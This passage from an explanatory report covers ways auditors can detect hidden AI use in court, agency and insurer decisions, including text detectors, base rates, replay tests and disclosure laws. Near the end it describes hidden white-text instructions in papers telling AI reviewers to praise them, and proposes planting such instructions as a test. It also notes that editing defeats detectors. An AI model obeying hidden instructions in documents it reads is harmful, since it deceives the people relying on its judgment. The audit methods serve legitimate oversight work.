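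Auditors can also compare a document with what the same person wrote before chatbots were common, looking at sentence length, punctuation or how often the writer uses words like "however". This method suits judges better than most officials because judges leave years of signed prose. Researchers have begun to describe that prose systematically, as *The Law as Language* (2026) does for the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. But clerks draft many opinions and often stay only a year or two, so a sudden change of style may just reflect a new clerk.

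### How often they are wrong

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Moving the cut-off for flagging a text improves one rate but worsens the other. *IdeaLens*, for example, ran its detectors on 80,000 human documents and set the cut-off so that they would flag 1 per cent of them.

Pangram has done well in independent tests on everyday prose. In a 2025 working paper, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared it with two other commercial detectors and an open-source one. Only Pangram kept its false positive rate at or below 0.5 per cent without missing much of the AI text.

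AI-written text is harder to detect in legal documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes tests on filings whose invented citations made the researchers confident that AI was involved. The detectors Pangram and EditLens either failed to recognise the AI text or needed extensive tuning. Legal writing is repetitive and has a narrow vocabulary, which leaves fewer cues for a detector to use, and the companies may not have trained their products on it. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same set of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit.

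Pangram 4 did worse still on mathematical proofs, detecting only 32.4 per cent of AI-written ones when it received text extracted from a PDF (*SnapJudge*, 2026). Extraction damages formulas far more than ordinary sentences, so it should affect court rulings less. But courts and agencies publish most of their documents as PDFs, so an auditor should check what text the detector received.

Editing AI-written text makes it harder to detect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a study in which editing reduced detection from 70.3 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

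Most people do little or no better than chance at telling AI text from human text. Suvanto and colleagues cite several experiments in which readers were right 50 to 55 per cent of the time. Heavy users of chatbots seem to be an exception. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a 2025 study in which such people were accurate and the AI-text detector Pangram only matched them. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT every day and says that a ruling "sounds like AI" may therefore be worth listening to, but it is hard to say how far to trust that lawyer without testing them on rulings of known origin.

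### What one flag is worth

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 judicial opinions. If AI wrote 2 per cent of them, the detector will flag 180 of the 200 AI-written opinions and 49 of the 9,800 human ones. If AI wrote only 0.2 per cent, it will flag 18 of the 20 AI-written opinions and about 50 of the 9,980 human ones.

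| Share of opinions written by AI | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 40 | 98% |
| 2% | 180 | 49 | 79% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 50 | 26% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. In the last row, a flagged opinion was probably written without AI, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise that the detector wrongly flags only one human-written text in 200. Nobody knows which row describes real courts. In the judges' survey, 1.8 per cent of judges said they had used AI to draft filed documents, but the share of opinions drafted with AI may be different, and some judges may not have admitted using it.

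Other evidence can make a flag much more reliable. With these error rates, a flag multiplies the odds that AI wrote the text by 90/0.5, or 180. If the odds start at 1 to 499, as in the last row of the table, the flag raises them to about 1 to 3, which is the 26 per cent shown there. If the opinion also cites a case that doesn't exist, and that alone makes AI use as likely as not, the flag raises the probability to more than 99 per cent. A detector is therefore more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching thousands of opinions for suspects.

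### Why totals can be sound when accusations are not

An auditor who only wants to know how common AI drafting is can subtract the false flags without knowing which ones they are. The detector flags AI-written documents at the rate of its sensitivity and human ones at its false positive rate, so

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Prevalence here is the share of documents that AI wrote. Rearranging gives

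prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

In the 2 per cent example, the detector flags 229 of 10,000 opinions, or 2.29 per cent. The formula correctly gives (2.29 − 0.5) / (90 − 0.5), or 2 per cent. But if the auditor published the names of the 229 judges whose opinions were flagged, 49 would be wrongly accused.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. In the 0.2 per cent example, the detector flags about 0.68 per cent of opinions. If the auditor believed the false positive rate was 0.3 per cent instead of 0.5, the estimate would double to 0.4 per cent, and with a rate of 0.7 per cent it would fall below zero. An estimate of total AI use is therefore hardly more reliable than an accusation against a single opinion when AI use is rare. When it is common, small errors in the false positive rate matter little, and the main concern is sensitivity.

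Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate on the type of document they are studying by running it on examples from before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. People wrote practically all of these, so any flag can be counted as a false positive. Sensitivity can't be measured the same way, because nobody has a set of real rulings known to be AI-written.

Auditors can also estimate how many documents in a collection are AI-assisted without classifying any of them. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, counted published papers that used words language models favour, such as "crucial" and "additionally". In 2024, about 1,580,000 papers contained at least two of eight such words, compared with about 849,000 if the number had kept growing at its fastest rate from before 2023. The surplus of 731,000 was 12.2 per cent of that year's papers.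 Papers containing two of the words "red", "blue" and "yellow" showed no such surplus, so the cause was probably not a change in the database. The method cannot identify which papers make up the surplus, and some authors may have picked up the words from reading AI prose. Auditors could use the same method on a ministry's letters or a tribunal's decisions if there were enough of them.

### Parliaments and government publications

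Suvanto and colleagues applied their classifier to written statements in the UK Parliament and motions in the Swedish one. For each language, they took 1,400 texts from before 2022, had a language model summarise each one, and had a model write a full text from the summary alone. This imitates a politician who gives a chatbot a few key points. They trained the classifier on the original and generated texts, then ran it on 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026.

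The researchers did this in two ways, first judging each text as a whole and then flagging it if any single paragraph looked AI-written.

| Period | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (Sweden: 2021–22) | 0.13% | 2.35% | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2024 (Sweden: 2023–24) | 0.29% | 6.09% | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 (Sweden: 2024–25) | 0.23% | 8.09% | 4.73% | 7.99% |
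| 2026 (Sweden: 2025–26) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The first row serves as the false positive rate. The researchers also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" and read the ones that contained them, but none of those disclosed using AI.

The Swedish whole-text figures are the most convincing, since they rise every year from a baseline of one false flag. The British whole-text figure for 2026 covers only four months and must come from fewer than ten statements. The British paragraph figures involve more texts but need the correction. If the classifier's sensitivity is 90 per cent, 15.45 per cent becomes (15.45 − 2.35) / (90 − 2.35), or about 15 per cent. If it is 50 per cent, the result is 27 per cent. A sensitivity that low is quite possible, because the classifier was trained on texts that two particular models wrote from scratch, and a minister's staff may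 use another model or only ask for a rewrite.

The paragraph method is more likely to wrongly flag longer texts, because each paragraph gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If each paragraph has a 0.2 per cent chance of a false flag, a 12-paragraph statement has a 2.4 per cent chance and a 24-paragraph statement has a 4.7 per cent chance. The British rate had already risen to 3.5 per cent in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only a month. The rise may be chance, since it amounts to about nine extra statements. Using 3.5 per cent as the false positive rate would still leave an estimate of about 14 per cent for 2026.

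Atkinson and O'Bryan tested the proposal described earlier, using traces of AI writing to check what governments disclose, on 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources. They compared documents from 2021 with documents from 2024 to 2026. Pangram detected almost no AI text in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant amount. By Pangram's measure, the average document from the Chinese internet regulator was 13 per cent AI-written (95 per cent interval 7 to 19), and the average essay in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, was 10 per cent (4 to 17). These figures are average fractions of text, not shares of documents, so 10 per cent could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every essay or the whole of every tenth essay.

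Grants from Pangram, which sells AI-text detectors, helped pay for this study. The company benefits when its detector finds AI-written text, but the near-zero scores for 2021 are a check that doesn't rely on the company's claims. They are less reassuring about the results for China, because there is little independent evidence of how well the detector works on Chinese text.

The Federal Register is the most relevant American source for finding hidden AI in decisions, because agencies publish their rules and notices there. An essay in an army journal, by contrast, explains its author's ideas about doctrine and doesn't decide anything about anyone. Pangram found no sign of AI in the 86 Federal Register documents from 2026, all of which contained AI-related keywords. It also found none in the White House science office's documents, but only five were from 2026, so that result tells us very little.

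### Lawsuits in federal and state courts

The largest rise appears in documents that people send to courts rather than those that courts issue. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram on 1,600 federal civil complaints filed between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before chatbots spread. The flagged share was 1.0 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024 and 10.5 per cent in 2025, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, and reached 18.0 per cent in early 2026.

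One false flag in 800 is a rate of 0.125 per cent, though a true rate of up to 0.7 per cent could produce the same result. The choice between these rates makes little difference here. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the 2026 figure of 18 per cent is corrected to 19.9 per cent using the lower rate and 19.4 per cent using the higher one. Sampling error matters more, because if each year contributed about 200 complaints, the 18 per cent has a margin of error of about five points either way. The complaints came from RECAP, a public archive built partly from documents that users of the courts' paid database have shared, so cases that attract attention may be overrepresented.

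Georgetown Law objects that Pangram is a "black-box algorithm" and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite was not tested on legal text. It adds that detectors have wrongly flagged non-native English speakers, who may be common among people without lawyers. The 800 older complaints largely resolve the first objection, because they are legal text and Pangram flagged almost none of them. They resolve the second only if the people who file complaints and the way they write have changed little. If many more non-native speakers have begun to sue since 2023, the false positive rate could have risen, but it would have had to rise from about 0.1 to 18 per cent to explain the whole increase in flagged complaints.

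The older complaints don't measure the detector's sensitivity, because a detector that misses most AI text can also raise few false alarms. Stanford HAI's experience with Pangram on legal filings suggests that Pangram may miss a lot of AI text, so Shah and Levy's figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

Georgetown Law's critique is stronger on causes. Shah and Levy also found that the share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from about 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent. They argue that the pattern is hard to explain without AI, though they say they have not identified a causal effect. The critique points to household debt and to the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. Those factors might explain why more people are suing, but someone driven to court by debt may still have had ChatGPT write the complaint.

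A cruder method supports the same conclusion. *The New Pro Se* (2026) scores complaints on how uniform their sentence lengths are, how many typical AI words they contain and how varied their vocabulary is, then flags them using a threshold based on pre-AI complaints. It reports a net increase in flagged complaints of 9.8 per cent overall and 13.9 per cent among those not written on a standard form. The paper presents this measure as a proxy for AI-style drafting, not as direct detection of AI use.

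Stanford researchers addressed the missing sensitivity differently, using a database of court cases in which judges had criticised parties for fictitious citations and treating those filings as known AI text. They combined these with controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A tool called ScoreMix estimates what share of new filings resembles the hallucinated ones more than it resembles filings from before ChatGPT. The researchers applied this method to four state courts and estimated that AI-assisted drafting was near zero in 2022 but accounted for more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

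This is probably the best of the court studies, because it calibrates the detector on real legal filings. However, its known AI texts come from people who didn't check their citations and got caught. A filing that a lawyer drafted with AI and then half rewrote would resemble those texts less, so the method may undercount careful users. Stanford HAI describes the estimates as conservative.

### Judges' opinions

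Nothing comparable exists for the opinions that judges sign. *The Bench-to-Bar AI Convergence* (Reynolds, 2026), an August blog post for a company that sells professional courses, says that an analysis of more than 2,000 federal appeals decisions found signs of AI authorship. The post does not identify the researchers or the detector, and it omits both the share of opinions flagged and the false positive rate. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent would flag about ten of 2,000 opinions even if judges and clerks had written them all without AI. Until the analysis itself is available, the post is not usable evidence that appeals courts draft with AI or of how often they do so.

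The study would be worth doing properly because appeals opinions are public, long and plentiful, and decades of them predate ChatGPT. But even if a detector correctly flags AI-written text in an opinion, the judge may not have used AI, because judges copy from the parties' briefs. ABA Journal's *How federal appeals judges' opinions change as they get older* describes a study that compared the opinions of 42 federal appeals judges with the briefs in each case and found verbatim copying, slightly more of it among older judges. If chatbots write a growing share of briefs, AI-written sentences will appear in opinions by judges who have never used a chatbot. A careful study would therefore remove any passage that also appears in a brief before running the detector. The same applies to trial courts, where the winning lawyer may have drafted the entire order, as in the Georgia divorce case.

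### Disputes over single documents

In autumn 2026, US Justice Department lawyers in a Texas criminal case about illegal voting ran the defence's filings through the AI detector Pangram. Cole (2026), in *'Defense by ChatGPT'*, quotes their complaint that answering the defence's motions was like responding to "a robot that is attempting to practice law". *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the federal court had recently begun requiring lawyers to disclose generative AI use, and that some of the defence filings did disclose it. Mario Herrera, one of the two defence lawyers, said they had turned to AI under time pressure after his co-counsel had a medical emergency. He called "defense by ChatGPT" a label and "not a factual statement".

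The Pangram detector added little for filings that already disclosed AI use. It could have mattered for any filings that did not disclose it, because the lawyers might have broken the court's rule. The government's main complaint was that the motions were frivolous. A judge can determine that by reading them, and a detector would not help.

In May 2026, a detector flagged about half of the text of an opinion by a magistrate judge in Oklahoma as AI-written. With a tool like Pangram, such a score means that the software classified about half of the text as AI-written, not that there is a 50 per cent chance that the judge used AI. The chance that the software is right about any of that text depends on its error rates for magistrates' opinions and on how the accuser chose this one to test. A high score is fairly strong evidence if someone tests a single opinion because a citation looks wrong.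 It is weaker evidence if someone tests several thousand opinions and publicises the highest score, because a few high scores are to be expected even if humans wrote them all.

An auditor could test the score by running the same detector on the magistrate's opinions from before 2022 and on other magistrates' opinions in the same kind of case. If those also score around half, the score is not evidence of AI use. If they score near zero, the auditor could check whether the flagged passages match a party's brief or a standard text that the court reuses. The next step is to ask the judge and the clerks for the drafts. A score can justify that request, but disciplining anyone on the score alone would be reckless.

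Even perfect detection would show only who worded the reasons for a decision, not who made it, since an official can follow a model's answer and still write the reasons personally. *IdeaLens* trains detectors on outlines of documents, rather than their wording, to try to identify ideas that came from AI. This might reveal that an argument came from AI, but it is unlikely to reveal who chose the outcome, because an official and a model would both record a refusal as "refused".

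## Detecting AI judgments from timing, consistency and outcomes

Many decisions leave no prose to analyse, such as when a benefits officer ticks "refuse" or a reviewer gives a grant application 3 out of 5. An auditor can still check how quickly the decisions came and whether they follow a pattern that people rarely produce on their own.

### Telling a model's scores from a person's

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a detector that estimates whether a person or a language model scored a set of items, based on the items and their scores, without any written reasons. The researchers had peer review in mind, where someone who lets a chatbot review a paper can type "N/A" in the comment box and submit only the ratings.

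The researchers started with four collections of human judgments: ratings of chatbot answers on five qualities, comparisons between two chatbot answers, reviews of papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS, and rankings of answers by relevance. They then collected the same kinds of judgments from 20 language models.

The detector uses the scores and measurements of the judged text, such as its length, vocabulary, readability and use of hedging words. A small language model also rates the text's style, wording and format, and scores it on the original judge's scale. These features help because language models tend to favour long, polished, confident writing. The detector learns how people's and models' scores vary with these features from judgments whose source is known. It then gives each new judgment a number, with higher numbers for judgments that look more like a model's. A single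 high score for a long answer is weak evidence that a model gave it, since the answer may simply be good, so the detector adds up the numbers for a group of judgments from the same source.

The researchers report the results as F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really came from AI) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

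A detector that flags 80 of 100 AI groups and 20 of 100 human groups has 80 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall, so its F1 is also 80 per cent. One that flags all 200 groups has perfect recall but only 50 per cent precision, so its F1 is 67 per cent.

On the comparisons between two chatbot answers, F1 was 63.9 per cent for single judgments and 85.0 per cent for groups of 16. The first score is poor, because flagging every judgment would score higher if half of them came from AI. Larger groups help because a model's habits recur from one judgment to the next, while chance variation partly cancels out. Adding up 16 judgments multiplies a consistent tendency by 16 but the typical random variation by only four, so the tendency becomes four times as large relative to the variation. If the errors were independent, a detector that classified about 64 per cent of single judgments correctly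 would classify about 92 per cent of groups of 16 correctly. F1 isn't the same as accuracy, but the smaller improvement in the study suggests that some errors recur within a group.

Ratings of chatbot answers resemble official decisions only loosely, because the people who gave them had no statute to apply and no applicant waiting for the result. Real decisions also tend to contain less information. A licence decision, for example, has only two possible values. When the researchers kept only one of the five NeurIPS ratings, F1 fell from 97.2 to 72.3 per cent. When they merged the seven-point scale for comparing chatbot answers into three points, F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7 per cent.

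An office where staff use whichever chatbot they like would be even harder to audit. On the five-quality ratings, F1 fell from 99.8 to 66.9 per cent when the AI judgments came from a mixture of models. Judgments from models that users rate more highly were also harder to detect, so models released since the study may be more difficult still. The study used unaltered AI judgments, whereas an official may overrule some of a model's answers. The method looks most promising for peer review, grant scoring and exam marking, where one person gives many detailed scores.

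### What a time stamp can prove

The best-known timing evidence comes from American health insurance. The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records of the insurer Cigna and found that its doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", picked out bills on which the procedure did not match a diagnosis that Cigna accepts for it, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The refusal letters told patients that a medical director had found their test or treatment not medically necessary.

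Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures and that its refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all claims. In a longer statement, Cigna said it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, and medical directors review those whose codes don't match. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says a physician reviews each of these claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

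Cigna has a fair point about AI, since a program can match codes against a list without machine learning. A fast refusal suggests automation at most, as does the rejection Derek Mobley received at 1:50 a.m. But the 94 per cent figure is no defence against the complaint about speed, which concerns the other 6 per cent. ProPublica's figures are evidence of nominal review, whatever kind of software produced the list.

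Batch processing makes timing evidence harder to interpret, because a system may record when a doctor submitted claims but not when the doctor read them. A doctor who spent 20 minutes reading 50 claims, an average of 24 seconds each, and then submitted them together would leave 50 time stamps in the same second.

Counting refusals avoids this problem. According to a Cigna scorecard, one medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Working eight hours a day for 40 days and doing nothing else, the director would have had about 9.5 seconds per claim. Someone might be able to compare two codes in that time, but nobody could read a patient's file. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecard figures were total refusals, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

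### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they say its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the case. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) proceed for some plaintiffs, citing Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. If the plans promise a doctor's review, the patients don't have to show that PxDx is AI.

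The plaintiffs do have to show that Cigna used PxDx on their own bills, which an average over 300,000 refusals can't establish. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that, after Cigna submitted an affidavit, Drozd accepted that three of the six plaintiffs had no standing to claim that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their treatment. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx on certain bills of two other plaintiffs, including drug tests, but denied using it on a CT scan for one of them.

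One of those two plaintiffs left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remain. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

Time stamps can set an upper limit on how long someone spent reading a file. If a 9,000-word file reaches an officer at 10:00 and the officer signs a decision at 10:04, the officer has not read it all, because that would take about 36 minutes at 250 words a minute. This doesn't prove that an AI was involved, since a colleague may have read the file and briefed the officer, or a single fact, such as an unpaid fee, may have settled the matter. A long interval proves even less, since the officer may have left the file open over lunch. Comparing the same officer's times on similar files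 before and after an AI tool became available is more informative.

### Replaying old cases

In a replay test, an auditor runs past cases through the suspected tool and compares its output with the recorded decisions. Suppose a licensing office bought a tool that recommends whether to grant or refuse each application. The auditor picks 200 decisions at random from the year before the purchase and 200 from the year after, and gives the tool each file as it stood on the day of the decision. The tool's output matches 160 of the earlier decisions and 194 of the later ones.

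The tool can't have influenced the earlier decisions, so they show how often officers reach the same answer without it. That was 80 per cent of the time, as one would expect if many applications are easy. The figure for the later decisions is 97 per cent. The rise of 17 percentage points has a margin of error of about six points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The auditor can also estimate how many outcomes the tool changed. Suppose that, after the purchase, officers either copied the tool's answer or decided as they had before, when they agreed with it 80 per cent of the time. Agreement of 97 per cent then means they copied it in about 85 per cent of cases, because 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 80 = 97. That is 170 of the 200 files. In 136 of those, the officers would have given the same answer anyway, so the tool changed about 34 outcomes. The test can't identify which 34, so it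 can't prove that any particular applicant was refused a licence because of the tool.

This estimate assumes that nothing else changed between the two years. Several innocent explanations could account for some or all of the rise, and testing each one requires a separate comparison.

| Innocent explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The later applications were easier | Experienced officers decide a sample from both years again, without seeing the earlier answers |
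| New rules moved officers towards the tool's answers | A similar office that follows the same rules but has no tool |
| New staff decide differently | Only officers who worked there in both years |
| The vendor retrained the tool on the office's later decisions | The version that the office originally bought |
| Officers now write file summaries in the tool's terms | The applicants' original documents |

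If agreement in a similar office without the tool rose by three percentage points over the same period, from 158 to 164 of 200, something that affected both offices might explain three of the 17 points, leaving 14. If the vendor trained the tool on the office's earlier decisions, however, the initial 80 per cent is too high and the true rise is larger.

Language models make replay harder because they don't always give the same answer twice. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, cite tests in which some models were inconsistent on up to half of the legal disputes, even with the randomness setting at zero. An auditor should therefore run each file several times, with the prompt and model version that the office used. If officers used private chatbots, there may be nobody who knows which prompt or version that was.

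Replaying cases on a substitute model could easily fail. Li and colleagues describe one method that had a single model score the items and compared its scores with the recorded ones, and it did no better than guessing. (The appendix to their paper describes the method differently, as asking the model outright whether the scores came from a person.)

### Breaks at the date of deployment

An auditor who can't access the tool can still look for a sudden change in outcomes when the office started using it. The usual method is to fit a trend to the months before that date, extend it, and compare it with what happened. If an office refused between 28 and 32 per cent of applications every month for two years, and then 41 per cent from the month it started using the tool, something changed that month.

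ProPublica found that Cigna had forecast such a break itself. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test without review. In an internal presentation, it estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. An outsider with the claims data could presumably have dated the change. But Cigna introduced a stricter coverage rule and the software that enforces it at the same time, so the break alone could not show which of them caused the refusals. Doctors enforcing the same rule by hand might have refused just as many claims.

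Comparing offices helps an auditor judge whether a tool or something else changed the decisions. If five offices adopted a tool in five different months and refusals jumped in each office when it adopted the tool, a national change in the law is an unlikely cause. The auditor should also test for jumps on dates when nothing happened. If jumps of the same size appear on those dates, the jump at deployment is weak evidence that the tool had an effect.

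Some AI use changes individual decisions without changing the overall refusal rate, as when a tool turns ten approvals into refusals and ten refusals into approvals. The differences between officers may be more revealing. Suppose ten officers who receive similar applications used to refuse between 18 and 44 per cent of them, and after deployment all refuse between 29 and 33 per cent. They have probably started following the same source, but that source could be a new manual rather than an AI tool, so a comparison office is useful here too. If staff began using chatbots on their own at different times, there may be no single date to test.

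### Files with a planted error

The tests so far rely on decisions that officials made in their ordinary work. An auditor can also plant an error that should reach the final decision only if nobody checked the AI output. For example, the auditor could invent a licence application and have the tool's summary mention a 2019 conviction that appears nowhere in the documents. An officer who checks the summary against the file will find no conviction, so if the signed refusal cites one, the officer took it from the tool.

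The false detail has to come from the tool alone. If the auditor put the conviction on the application form and contradicted it in an attachment, a hurried officer without the tool could make the same mistake. In that case, the auditor would need to send the same files to an office that doesn't use the tool. If officers there repeated the error in 2 of 20 files and officers with the tool repeated it in 14 of 20, ordinary carelessness would be unlikely to explain the difference.

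Altering the tool's output works only for software that the institution controls. To detect the use of private chatbots, an auditor could adapt a trick from academic publishing. Li and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their papers, usually as white text on a white background, for any AI reviewer to give only positive feedback. An auditor could hide an instruction to use an odd but harmless phrase in the reasons, or to give a particular score if the form has no space for reasons. A person reading the page would not see it. But a model may not follow the instruction, or may reveal it to the user, so the absence of the phrase or score doesn't rule out AI use.

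Planted files test review more directly than timing does, because they show whether a person caught a specific mistake. But someone with authority over the office has to approve the deception, and the auditor must withdraw each file before it affects anyone or delays real applicants. Officers who hear about the test may check everything carefully for a month. An officer who catches a planted conviction may still follow the tool on questions of judgment, where there is no plain error to catch.

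### Do AI judges follow the rules too strictly?

Two 2026 studies suggest another possible sign of AI use. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The materials varied in whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, though sympathy should have made no legal difference. GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent regardless of sympathy, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and gave precedent less weight. When the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, and most of the judges reversed it.

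*Silicon Formalism* used a more ordinary case, a car accident in which the judge had to choose between the laws of two states. One state capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while the other allowed the full $750,000. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 chose the law that the experiment's designers considered correct. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so 52 per cent of the time. They seemed reluctant to apply the cap, perhaps because the plaintiff had suffered terrible injuries.

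The gap looks large enough to build a test on, but law students who decided the war crimes case behaved much like GPT-4o, so a run of strict rulings might come from a junior clerk rather than an AI. Models also differ in how often they follow the law. In the accident case, Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout followed the law only half the time. GPT-4.1 was still consistent, because it always applied the law of the state where both parties lived, even when the rule required the law of the place of the accident.

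The human figure is also a weak baseline for real courts because the judges had 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran add that one of the two legal tests in the experiment allows discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate choices. They also accept that running one model 200 times is more like questioning one person 200 times than questioning 200 judges, which makes the model's uniformity less surprising.

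How strongly a run of consistent rulings suggests AI involvement depends heavily on how often judges normally rule that way. Suppose a judge follows the stricter reading of the law in 20 rulings in a row. If judges normally do so 52 per cent of the time, the chance of such a run is about two in a million. If they normally do so 90 per cent of the time, the chance is about 12 per cent, and a court with many judges would produce several such runs without any AI. To know which rate is closer to the truth, auditors have to study how judges decide that type of case.

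Neither study tried to identify AI use from rulings, so unusual consistency is at most a reason to look further. Courts and agencies also train people to be consistent. A sudden change in one judge's habits would be more suspicious than a high level of strictness, particularly if colleagues who hear the same kinds of case did not change. An auditor who finds such a change could ask whether the judge had a new clerk, checklist or piece of software.

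## Disclosure rules and how far they are obeyed

Auditors would need fewer of these tests if institutions had to disclose their AI use. A growing number of laws require disclosure, but each applies only above some threshold of AI involvement, and the institution usually decides for itself whether it has crossed it. An auditor checking compliance must therefore first work out whether the law applied.

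### How much AI involvement triggers a duty

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation that makes such decisions must tell the people concerned and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The word "solely" sets a high threshold. Read literally, it would let a lender avoid the duty by having an employee sign each refusal, though European regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't count.

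The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. Someone who had been refused a loan asked how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA declined to give details, arguing that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the bank would not know how the score worked. Judge Lin saw the same problem with hiring software. A poor SCHUFA score almost always led to refusal, so the German court hearing the case had good evidence that the score influenced lenders. It will be harder to tell whether the ruling applies to lenders that refuse only some low scorers.

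New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's regulations define that phrase narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools.

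New rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's apply when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

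Colorado never enforced its 2024 AI Act and replaced it in May 2026. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. A tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law's start.

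### One vacancy under five rules

Suppose the employer from the earlier example receives 1,000 applications and buys a tool that scores every CV. The employer could use AI in three ways. Under method A, the recruiter reads only the 50 applications with the highest scores. Under method B, the recruiter reads all 1,000 and gives the score the same weight as experience and a written test. Under method C, the recruiter reads every CV without the scores, decides alone, and then has a chatbot draft the reasons.

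| Rule | A: top 50 read | B: score is one of three equal factors | C: chatbot drafts the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably applies to the 950 | Applies only if the recruiter really draws strongly on the score | Does not apply |
| New York City | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| California | Probably applies to the 950 | Does not apply if the recruiter meets the three conditions | Does not apply |
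| Colorado | Applies | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply |

Under method B, a small change in weighting can decide whether New York's law applies. The employer must publish an audit and notify applicants if the score counts for 40 per cent and the other two factors for 30 per cent each, but not if all three count equally. A recruiter who weighs the factors mentally may not know which weighting they used.

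Colorado's law does not cover Method C because the law excludes tools used "solely" to summarise, translate, draft or organise information for human review. If the recruiter pastes in a CV and asks whether to reject the applicant, the chatbot's answer is a recommendation and the exclusion no longer applies, but the finished letter could look the same either way. The law also excludes general chatbots whose terms prohibit using them for such decisions, provided nobody intends to use them that way. An employer might cite those terms when a recruiter has secretly used a private chatbot, even though the recruiter plainly intended that use.

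### Colorado's presumption of influence

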